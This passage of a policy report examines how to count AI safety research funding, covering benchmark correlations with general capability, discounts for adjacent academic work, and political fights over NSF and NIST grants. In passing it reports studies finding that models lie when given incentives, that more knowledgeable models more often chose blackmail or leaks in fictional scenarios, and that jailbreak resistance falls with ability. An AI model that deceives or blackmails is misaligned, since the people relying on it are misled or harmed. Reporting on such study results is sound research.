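| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Not favoring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Machine ethics | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
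| Weapons knowledge | WMDP (biosecurity) | Failing questions about hazardous biology | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked general ability closely. Safety scores mostly correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training (79.8% for MT-Bench, for example).

Robustness benchmarks varied in how strongly their scores correlated with general ability. The correlation was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models. It was 65.5% for AdvGLUE, which alters ordinary language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes, and 45.8% for a version with stronger attacks. But resistance to jailbreaks was slightly worse in more capable models, with correlations of −31.4% for prompts written by people and −28.4% and −42.8% for two automated attacks.

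Vision models showed the same split. Performance on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. The correlation was −41.8% for performance on images that an attacker had altered using the model's gradient.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration error compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. If a model always states the same confidence, the Brier score in its simplest form is

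(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, but the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. For vision models, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

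### Bias research passes

This test does not separate research on advanced AI from the rest of trustworthy AI. Bias benchmarks passed, even though fairness research is mostly about discrimination, while benchmarks used for alignment and scalable oversight, two areas central to AI safety in the narrow sense, failed. A funder that excluded every project with a benchmark above 40% could keep a study of stereotypes in chatbots and drop one on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

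The test doesn't favor the broad sense of "AI safety" either. Benchmarks for jailbreaks, sycophancy and weapons knowledge passed, and all three topics are relevant to advanced AI. The older robustness benchmarks, which are typical of trustworthy-AI research, failed.

Some bias research does track general ability. In the second part of BBQ, the text supplies the missing information. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, because a model mainly has to understand what it reads. BBQ includes this part only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety measure.

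The low correlations are also less certain than the high ones. Treating the 26 chat models as independent gives a 95% interval of about −6% to 64% for Discrim-Eval and about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Discrim-Eval could therefore fail the test, as MT-Bench clearly does.

### Correlation doesn't measure what a project adds

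The test compares finished models, while a funder wants to know what a particular project changed. Suppose that, on some safety benchmark, models typically gain half a point for each point of general ability. One team's training method raises a model's safety score by 12 points and its ability by 2. Another team trains a larger model, which raises safety by 12 points and ability by 20. The trend explains 1 point of the first team's safety gain and 10 points of the second's:

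gain beyond the trend = change in safety − 0.5 × change in ability

The first team therefore added 11 points and the second added 2, although the benchmark's correlation with ability is the same for both. The 0.5 in this formula is a slope, which can't be inferred from the correlation alone. Nostalgebraist, a commenter on the *Bitter Lesson* post, also argued that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with ability. adamk largely agreed, and added that if scores vary little between models, a targeted safety method will usually stand out even when the correlation is high.

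Past safety research can also produce a high correlation with general ability. Another commenter, shash42, noted that more capable models tend to be newer and may have benefited from more safety work. If every developer started removing weapons knowledge from its latest models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. adamk accepted that the correlations don't establish causes and depend on which models the researchers include.

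In fact, adamk and colleagues hope that researchers will find training methods that make safety improve with ability. A project that achieved this could make its own benchmark fail the test, so the test is awkward for counting past grants. Someone planning new research might reasonably move on to another problem, but the original grant would still have paid for safety research.

### A low correlation isn't enough

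Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with general ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would usually have a low correlation, and so might a well-designed benchmark for a trivial problem. A low correlation for a bias benchmark therefore doesn't show that bias research reduces the risk of severe harm from advanced AI.

Necessary safety research may also make models more capable. A monitor that checks software for sabotage needs the ability to analyze code, and a developer could use that ability to build a model that programs better. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require advances in general ability, and that safety researchers can leave those advances to others. This is sensible advice for choosing a project, but it doesn't show that the monitor has no safety value, especially if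 other developers would soon have made the same advance in programming.

If better models will solve a problem, the case for leaving it to other researchers is strongest when money is scarce. adamk and colleagues worry that once AI is automating AI research, developers may set aside little computing power for safety and could waste that little on making models smarter. This resembles the objection that companies would do much robustness research anyway. But a problem can cause serious harm before better models solve it.

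A benchmark that tracks general ability may also be weak evidence about the field that uses it. GPQA's questions were meant to be hard enough for experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's own score measures how much science it knows, not whether a person could supervise it. Ren and colleagues are right that a high GPQA score is poor evidence of better oversight, but that isn't enough to dismiss research on oversight. They also argue that many oversight methods are general improvements under another name, but benchmark correlations alone can't establish this broader claim.

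Benchmarks leave out a lot of safety research. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks specified in advance. They also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Ren and colleagues did not test work on transparency, anomaly detection or hidden triggers because those areas had no well-established benchmarks, so most mechanistic interpretability is untested.

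### What newer models show

Later studies mostly support the distinction between accuracy and honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) finds out what a model believes, then gives it a reason to lie and checks whether its statement matches that belief. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not consistently more honest.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet were about equally accurate (86% and 85%) but scored 69% and 94% for honesty. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, GPT-5 had the highest score for factual accuracy (0.76) and the lowest for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models in that evaluation, however, the two scores had a slight positive correlation.

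Agents can look safe just because they fail to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models on phone tasks that included risky moments. General performance correlated at 0.91 with producing a relevant action at those moments, but at only 0.24 with choosing the safe action once a model had produced a relevant one. With eight models, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, which is too wide to show that safe choices are unrelated to ability. Separating safe choices from failures to act is still useful.

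Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of analysis most directly in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, running agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. R-Judge's official score correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognized as harmless correlated with it at only 0.16. The same benchmark can therefore pass or fail a test for tracking general ability, depending on how researchers score it.

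The official score also has a basic flaw. A program that called every record unsafe would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. In the larger group, models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). This partly agrees with the 2024 results, in which greater ability also went with worse behavior on some tests.

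### Applying the test before there are results

A grant reviewer can't calculate a correlation for a method that doesn't exist yet. NSF still tried to apply the principle through its rule against safety gains that are mainly a side effect of accuracy. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, interpreted the rule as a ban on research with high capabilities externalities.

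NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and how the researchers would validate their techniques. But it didn't require applicants to estimate or measure their work's effect on general ability, so reviewers had to judge from the description whether a proposal broke the rule.

Hendrycks had already tried to make such judgments for whole research areas by considering how much progress in general ability would help with each area's problem, and how much progress on that problem would help general ability. He wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence that honesty improves with ability by default, and later studies mostly support this. But ETHICS and ImageNet-A, which he helped create, had correlations with general ability of 82.2% and 97.9% in 2024, so even someone who has thought carefully about this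 problem can build a safety benchmark that tracks ability.

Plausible arguments are poor evidence here because they often support opposite conclusions. A reviewer could have predicted that smarter models would be harder to fool, which ANLI would have supported, or that attackers would keep finding new weaknesses, which the jailbreak results would have supported.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a questionnaire that reviewers could adapt. It includes questions on whether a project advances ordinary AI tasks, whether its safety gains come from advancing other capabilities, and how it might speed up general progress. The answers would help reviewers notice obvious problems, but applicants have a reason to play those problems down. Ren and colleagues list the wish to appeal to grantmakers as a cause of safetywashing.

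A more reliable approach would be to ask applicants to name the model, the safety measure and a few tests of general ability they plan to use, then report all the scores before and after applying their method to that model. If the safety measure is known to track general ability, reviewers could ask for a better one, such as calibration error instead of the Brier score. NSF already required a final report within 120 days of a grant's end, so a funder could collect the results in that report.

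Correlation with general ability can't be measured for every component of trustworthy AI. A legal study of who pays for damage by AI agents has no benchmark score, and it is unclear what "general ability" means for a controller that runs only a power grid. Where it can be measured, a high correlation at the proposal stage is a reason to ask for better evidence, but not to discount the grant. Once there are results, a funder could reasonably discount the part of a safety gain that the rise in general ability explains.

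## Can adjacent research be counted in part?

A funder can discount grants for research on neighboring problems instead of counting them in full or not at all. For example, each dollar of such research could count as 20 cents spent directly on advanced-AI risk. Choosing the rate is difficult. Two blog posts from 2020 suggest ways to set it, one with a single discount for all of academia and the other with a score for each research area.

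### How much do academics contribute without trying to?

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, questioned the common claim that hardly anyone works on AI safety. He posted it on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. A careers group in that movement, 80,000 Hours, had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on making AI safe. Leech thought such figures were too low because they left out academics in neighboring fields.

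His argument depends mostly on size. If even a little research on current systems helps people control far more advanced ones, academia could contribute a lot simply because it is enormous. Leech estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of academic AI research that makes AI more capable.
- S is the share that makes present systems safer, which he calls short-term safety.
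- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of extremely advanced AI.

Here is an example with invented values. Suppose C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then

(0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.0045 + 0.0020 = 0.65%

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. If the number is 90,000, the relevant share is 585 people. He then assumed that adjacent work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 117 direct researchers. He compared this with a 2019 review of safety research that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. On these estimates, academia would contribute about as much as the people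 who were trying to solve the problem.

Leech meant 80% to be a harsh discount. He also left out industry and several advantages of universities, such as senior researchers who can train students, influence on policy and access to government money. The table shows how changing one value affects the example.

| Change | Relevant academics | Equivalent direct researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 117 |
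| 84,000 academics instead of 90,000 | 546 | 109 |
| 103,000 academics instead of 90,000 | 670 | 134 |
| S is 6% instead of 2% | 945 | 189 |
| CS is 1% instead of 5% | 261 | 52 |
| CS is 20% instead of 5% | 1,800 | 360 |
| SL is 1% instead of 10% | 59 | 12 |
| SL is 30% instead of 10% | 1,755 | 351 |

The size of the field is the easiest of these numbers to check, but it makes little difference. SL strongly affects the result because it multiplies both halves of the formula, and it is also the value people disagree about most. Someone who sets SL low because adjacent research seldom helps, and then applies the 80% discount for the same reason, counts the same doubt twice.

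The formula is less favorable to trustworthy-AI programs than to academia as a whole. In the example, 405 of the 585 relevant academics are doing capabilities research that happens to help. Trustworthy-AI grants mostly belong in the second half of the formula, where only SL and the discount matter. For $80 million of such grants, the result is $80 million × 0.10 × 0.20, or $1.6 million. So Leech could be right about academia even if these programs contribute very little.

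Leech was highly confident that academia's contribution was notable but had low confidence in his estimates. He later commented that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

### Does it matter what researchers are trying to do?

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, replied that the discount should probably be larger. He thought that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else probably won't help much with some of the core problems. He gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being about right.

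Shlegeris also suggested estimating the discount from results. His impression was that direct researchers produced about 70% of the value. If the 110 direct researchers in the example produced that share, the other 30% would equal the work of about 47 more (110 × 30/70). Each of the 585 academics would then be about 8% as effective as a direct researcher, a discount of 92%. This result still depends on the number of relevant academics used in the formula. With 1,800 instead of 585, the same 70% would imply a discount of about 97%.

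Leech agreed that weighting research by its value would be better than counting researchers and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way. Nobody in the thread mentioned such a review, so the 70% is one person's judgment. Shlegeris did have some evidence. Leech's own post listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including adversarial training, and Shlegeris named two pieces of direct work from a review of 2019 that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had happened across.

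They also differed on how well general research skill transfers. Leech had counted experienced academics as an advantage, but Shlegeris's impression was that most academic safety researchers have advisers who don't have very good ideas about long-term alignment. Leech said he had been assuming that skill transfers fairly well.

Vojta Kovařík asked how much less useful research becomes when the people doing it don't know that AI could cause a catastrophe. He said the loss might be only 10%, but that 98% wouldn't surprise him much. In the example, those losses would leave the equivalent of 527 and 12 direct researchers, respectively. He didn't take this as a reason to ignore academia, because if motivation matters that much, persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons could bring huge gains.

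No single discount makes sense if short-term and long-term safety might be separate classes of problem, a case Leech himself described. If they are, progress on one would have almost no effect on the other, and the relevance of adjacent research would be close to zero. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance of this and a 50% chance that adjacent research is worth 20 cents on the dollar. The expected value of $80 million in grants would be $8 million, but the true value would be either $16 million or almost nothing.

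The discount could also change over time. Another commenter expected general progress in AI to help with alignment at first, because any problem is easier to solve in a well-developed field. As the field grows and branches out, the commenter expected less of the new work to be relevant to alignment, unless alignment becomes one of the field's main topics. If so, a government that applied one discount to ten years of grants would undervalue the early ones or overvalue the late ones.

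### Every problem has large neighbors

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's central point but thought it applied to most problems. Little money goes directly into preventing aging, for example, yet much of the progress probably comes from the rest of biomedical research. Counting indirect help makes AI safety look less neglected relative to other causes only if AI safety gets more of it than they do. Another commenter compared Leech's argument to citing the large number of academics who study animals as evidence that animal welfare isn't neglected.

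Leech agreed that the ranking of causes would stay the same if each got the same proportion of indirect help. But he thought the absolute amount still mattered, because people planning safety work need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them.

A government that wants to know who could help with AI safety has good reason to look at adjacent fields. But if it wants to compare spending on AI safety with spending on pandemic preparedness, it has to count both the same way. If it counts part of robustness research toward AI safety but no immunology toward pandemic preparedness, AI safety will look better funded than it is.

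Leech also expected academia to do more safety research, perhaps eventually far more than effective altruists. That looks less likely now, since Transformer reports that AI companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do this work instead of universities. The commenter who raised animal welfare had thought it plausible that industry would get involved and academia never would. Trustworthy-AI programs mainly fund academics, so this shift is some reason not to assume that their grants will become more relevant on their own.

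### Giving each area its own weight

Leech acknowledged that adjacent fields weren't equally relevant but said he didn't know how to weight them. A few months later, Critch published scores for ten research areas, which could serve as weights. The table shows four of these areas that overlap with trustworthy AI, along with preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
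|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 |

Educational value is how much a researcher who wants to prevent extinction would gain from learning about the area. The neglect score compares an area's technical progress with what Critch thinks it needs.

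Critch's case for fairness is that it makes AI easier to govern, and he values interpretability partly for a similar reason. He worries that institutions full of AI systems could become opaque to one another, making it harder for them to cooperate and for anyone to govern them. He thinks preventing this may turn out to be the most important use of interpretability.

Critch gives robustness a low score because he expects companies to use progress on it mostly to release more AI products sooner, and because he thinks researchers in the field seldom reflect on how society works and so can't see the consequences of what they help to build.

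Paul Christiano disputed the first reason. Critch's view makes sense if a company releases a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, say 99%. Robustness research then brings the release forward, but the product is still 99% reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a product needs a combined 100 points for reliability and speed, and has 50 for reliability and 40 for speed. If robustness researchers add the missing 10 points, the company releases it with 60 for reliability. If engineers add them by making it faster, the company releases it with only 50, so the robustness research leads to a more reliable released product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he finds it roughly correct to treat it as the only factor.

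Neither offered data on how companies decide. The disagreement greatly affects a weighted total because robustness gets the most money. The next table applies Critch's scores to the robustness, interpretability and fairness lines from the earlier example of a funder that spends $800 million a year on AI. The last column swaps the robustness and fairness scores.

| Research area | Unweighted | With Critch's scores | With two scores swapped |
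|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | $48 million | × 0.1 = $4.8 million | × 0.6 = $28.8 million |
| Interpretability | $16 million | × 0.8 = $12.8 million | × 0.8 = $12.8 million |
| Fairness | $16 million | × 0.6 = $9.6 million | × 0.1 = $1.6 million |
| **Total** | **$80 million** | **$27.2 million** | **$43.2 million** |

With Critch's scores, robustness goes from the largest line to the smallest. Swapping two scores adds $16 million to the total, even though the grants are the same.

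Critch never proposed using his scores this way. He calls them "entirely subjective" and wrote them for students and researchers who were thinking of changing fields. He also says he essentially didn't adjust them for other researchers' judgment. His post doesn't imply that an area with 8 points does eight times as much good per dollar as an area with 1.

Critch's scores would be awkward as discounts in any case, because a discount compares adjacent research with research aimed directly at the problem. He gives preference learning only 1 out of 10 and says contributions to AI alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety, since they speed up the release of powerful systems. To be consistent, a funder that used his 1 out of 10 for robustness would also have to mark down most of its direct research, including alignment grants.

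His areas also don't match the budget lines well. His robustness score is for distribution shift, but the $48 million also covers other kinds of robustness and safety work. Accountability shares the table's top helpfulness score but has no line of its own in the budget example. Privacy has a $40 million line but no score, so including it could raise the $27.2 million by up to $40 million.

Even a score for the right area can mislead if its projects vary a lot. A commenter on Leech's post who worked on putting AI into hospital radiology clinics believed that more than 90% of explainability research at the time did very little to show how models work, and so had no relevance to existential safety. If that were true of the interpretability line, less than $1.6 million of it would count, instead of the $12.8 million Critch's score gives.

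### A weighted total, a range or separate lines?

Counting a project in part is more accurate in principle than counting all or none of it. A robustness project may well be somewhat useful to people worried about advanced AI, though less useful than a project designed for them, and only a fraction can express that. But people have to choose the fraction with very little evidence, and it largely determines the total. A figure of $27.2 million looks like a measurement of spending, although most of the difference between it and $80 million comes from one person's opinion of robustness research.

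Adding up weighted dollars also implies that one kind of research can replace another, which is only sometimes true. Another commenter on Leech's post pointed out that two methods for supervising AI may be substitutes, so neglecting one matters little, but that alignment and robustness probably both have to succeed. An AI system that has the right goals in testing but loses them in unfamiliar situations is still dangerous. A country could therefore have a respectable weighted total and no research on something essential.

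A range shows the uncertainty better than a single number. With Kovařík's discounts of 98% and 10%, $80 million of adjacent grants would count as between $1.6 million and $72 million. Few budget officials would find that range useful by itself, but it shows why they shouldn't rely on a single number.

Separate lines are better for a public record, as they are for ELSI research. A government could list adjacent research by component, in unweighted dollars, and let readers apply Critch's scores or their own weights. Leech did something similar when he published his model as an online spreadsheet and told readers to change the values before drawing conclusions. Weights are more appropriate inside a funding agency, which has to compare projects. If the agency discounts adjacent research by 80%, for instance, it should prefer $1 million of direct research to anything less than $5 million of adjacent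 research, other things being equal.

Reading the grants can also reduce the uncertainty. A weight of 10% might mean that every project helps a little, or that one in ten helps a lot and the rest don't help. In the second case, the funder should find the useful projects and count them in full. Suppose reviewers find that $10 million of the $80 million directly addresses advanced AI. With the same two discounts on the other $70 million, the total is between $11.4 million and $73 million. If they then find that $50 million of the adjacent research has no plausible use for advanced AI, the range narrows to between $10.4 million and $28 million, even though nobody has agreed on the discount.

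## Who gains from a broad or a narrow count?

Reading grants one by one would settle many arguments about the total, but the people who publish totals often have reasons to want a high or low one. A science agency facing questions about AI safety looks better reporting $105 million than $10 million. A group campaigning for more safety research would rather show that the government spends almost nothing on it.

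### A third of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

They list nine research problems for this money. The list includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias, so it overlaps with trustworthy-AI programs, though it leaves out privacy. But they mean research on "generalist, autonomous AI systems", so a study of bias in a frontier chatbot would count toward the one-third share, while one of bias in a credit score probably wouldn't. A funder who remembered only the words "safety and ethical use" could count both.

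NSF's AI spending shows how much this matters. NSF's web page *Super Intelligence*, whose title is the US government's new name for AI, puts the agency's investment in the field at over $700 million a year. A third of $700 million is about $233 million. As an illustration, the table applies the Federation of American Scientists' shares to the same amount.

| What counts toward the third | Annual spending | Share of budget | Extra money needed |
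|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy | $105 million | 15% | $128 million |
| Robustness, interpretability and fairness | $70 million | 10% | $163 million |
| Robustness and interpretability | $56 million | 8% | $177 million |
| One program the size of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10 million | 1.4% | $223 million |

A government can also get closer to a third by narrowing what it counts as AI research. NSF's figure includes money for using AI to speed up discovery in other sciences. If that money were half of the $700 million and officials decided it wasn't AI research, the budget would fall to $350 million. The $105 million in the first row would then be 30% of the budget instead of 15%, even though NSF hadn't funded any new projects.

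Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what funders spend on making AI more capable. If a funder aims to make safety and capabilities spending comparable, each misclassified project changes the gap between them by twice its budget. For example, counting a $10 million project to build a better language model as safety instead of capabilities shrinks the gap by $20 million.

The proposal also sounds more demanding when the starting share is lower. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. If spending were in the same proportion, reaching a third would take 11 to 33 times as much safety spending. A government that starts from 15% would need slightly more than double.

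### What people stand to gain

Officials gain the most from a broad count, because it lets them report more safety spending without moving any money. The public may not realize how little of that spending goes to research on advanced AI. This incentive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any government has padded its figures. An official could choose a broad definition simply because the law or the agency's own program already uses one.

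Companies have a similar incentive, since the one-third proposal applies to them too. They already pay for research that keeps their products from breaking, and a broad definition would let them count it as safety research. Transformer accuses AI companies of using safety research as public relations, warning that powerful models could be catastrophic and then reassuring people that they are the ones building a safe version. A larger safety budget, however defined, would support that reassurance.

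A narrow count helps people who want new money for work on advanced AI. Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, so most organizations in the field depend on private donors. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. That is over ten times the planned budget of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. The comparison makes a good case for more public funding, but it depends on leaving out the government's other grants on robustness and interpretability. Transformer has a stake in the subject because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

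A narrow count can turn potential allies into outsiders. A researcher who studies unreliable medical software has little reason to support a safety budget that excludes that work. The field could also lose critics it needs. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language studies of 50 years ago. The paper argues that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the scheming papers and may be too ready to see signs of rogue behavior.

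A wider definition wouldn't necessarily bring those critics in. Safety researchers avoid academic venues partly because publishing there is slow and universities can't offer enough computing power, and neither problem depends on how a government classifies its grants.

### Do extreme risks distract from present ones?

The dispute over what counts as AI safety research is partly about attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment that disputes their view. The argument is that vivid stories about extinction take politicians' limited time and funders' limited money away from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Some critics add that these stories benefit technology companies by shifting attention from what their products do now to what AI might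 do someday.

Others object to who gets to rank the risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's view that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But it argues that neither side of this debate adequately describes harms to the global South, where misinformation campaigns caused trouble before language models existed. On this view, moving money from extinction research to research on bias in American hiring software would still neglect those harms.

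The reverse charge is that attention to present harms crowds out preparation for worse ones. Discrimination already has identifiable victims, while a loss of control over AI may have none until it is too late. Bengio and colleagues warn that society took decades to confront climate change and that decades could be too long for AI. Critch makes a version of this charge when he worries that people will confuse existential safety with the safety of self-driving cars. Most of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards went to work on robots, vehicles and power systems, which fits the charge fairly well. But the awards would be evidence of displacement only if better proposals on advanced AI had been rejected in their favor.

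Both charges depend on the idea that one kind of research can grow only if the other shrinks. Suppose a government spends $100 million on AI safety in the broad sense, with 80% going to present harms. Alarm about extinction then leads it to spend $150 million, with 60% going to present harms. Funding for present harms rises from $80 million to $90 million, even though its share falls. Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future risks because they think the two often share causes and solutions, so the same work can help with both.

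The best direct test concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

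In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The headlines also raised their belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. This second effect was weaker in the third experiment and no longer clear after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

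One result suggested distraction: in the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, and there was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Throughout, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

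This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about funding. A survey respondent can give two risks a nine out of ten without choosing between them, as a grant committee must when it spends its money. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which is closer to setting a budget, but their main results are ratings.

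Private grants offer a little evidence on whether talk of extinction has taken money away from work on AI's present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after warnings about extinction made headlines around the world, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. One donor's grants don't rule out cuts by other funders, and the foundation may have planned the second grant before the headlines appeared. Still, anyone who says extinction talk has had this effect needs to name a funder that cut work on present harms because of it.

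### What left the British institute's remit

The UK comes closest to being an example. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-fueled disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The institute thus dropped a typical trustworthy-AI topic but continued to work on severe risks.

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation and both countries declined to sign a declaration on responsible AI. The timing suggests that fear of extinction had little to do with the change. The British government may have wanted to align itself with the US, or may simply have thought security would be easier to defend than safety.

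The institute's later research agenda doesn't look like a complete break from its earlier work, either. It includes AI's influence on people's opinions, which is close to disinformation. It also includes alignment, so the institute continued to work on safety in the narrow sense after losing the word "safety" from its name. The documented changes are to its name and remit. It is unclear how much money, if any, moved from bias to other topics.

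### The Senate's list of grants

American politicians made a broad count for the opposite purpose. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz published a report identifying 3,483 NSF grants that, in his view, promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. According to a rebuttal by the House Science Committee Democrats, the report put these at over 10% of all NSF grants awarded under President Biden. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* accompanied the release of the full database in February 2025 and puts the grants' total value at more than $2.05 billion.

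Cruz's aides had searched project descriptions for 699 key terms, including "women" and "diversify", according to Social Science Space's *Your Eyes May Widen at What Ted Cruz Designates as ‘Woke’* (2025). The search caught a lot of unrelated science. ProPublica found a $470,000 grant on the evolution of mint plants that probably made the list because its application used "diversify" to refer to the plants' biodiversity and "female" to describe a young scientist the project would support. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed a scientist whose flagged grant had helped middle schoolers broadcast a solar eclipse. A blogger checked a random sample and concluded that the "woke" label fit about 40% of the list (Astral Codex Ten, *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*). If that is right, a more careful count would have found about 1,400 grants.

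How large the total looked also depended on the budget people compared it with. The San Antonio Current, citing NPR, repeated a claim that the grants made up more than 20% of NSF's $9 billion budget. But $9 billion is roughly one year of NSF spending, and the list covers grants from several years, so the true share is much lower.

According to the same article, NSF staff used the list's terms to screen active awards. The screening is especially hard on fairness research, because researchers can hardly describe a project that checks whether risk scores work equally well for boys and girls without naming the groups. It could also flag technical safety grants, such as one on defending language models, for reasons unrelated to AI or to the program that funded them. NSF asks every applicant to explain the wider benefits of the research, and many mention recruiting women or minority students.

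### Canceled grants in court

NSF began canceling grants in April 2025, after announcing that research on DEI and on misinformation no longer fit its priorities. By summer it had canceled more than 1,500 grants.

Researchers and state governments sued, with mixed results. In June 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*, a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August, a judge in New York refused to make NSF restore grants in a case brought by 16 states. Later that month, the Supreme Court temporarily let the National Institutes of Health keep similar cancellations in place, reasoning that such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts. These rulings addressed jurisdiction, free speech and whether agencies had given adequate reasons, but not whether fairness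 or robustness research was worth funding.

### What NIST told its partners

The clearest example of officials treating safety and fairness as one thing comes from NIST. In early 2025, it told scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The article links this instruction to an order Trump issued that January, which aimed to rid AI development of "ideological bias".

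The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These misuse risks belong in a narrow count. He didn't mention loss of control, though an agency could study it under cybersecurity.

In 2026, NIST also took "safety" out of the name of the consortium that brings outside organizations into this work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security, one on risks and impacts, and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. Bias was therefore still a topic after "fairness" had become an unwelcome word, though it may not be quite the same topic. The administration often uses "bias" to mean political slant, and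 the group's name doesn't show which kind it will measure.

### "Super Intelligence"

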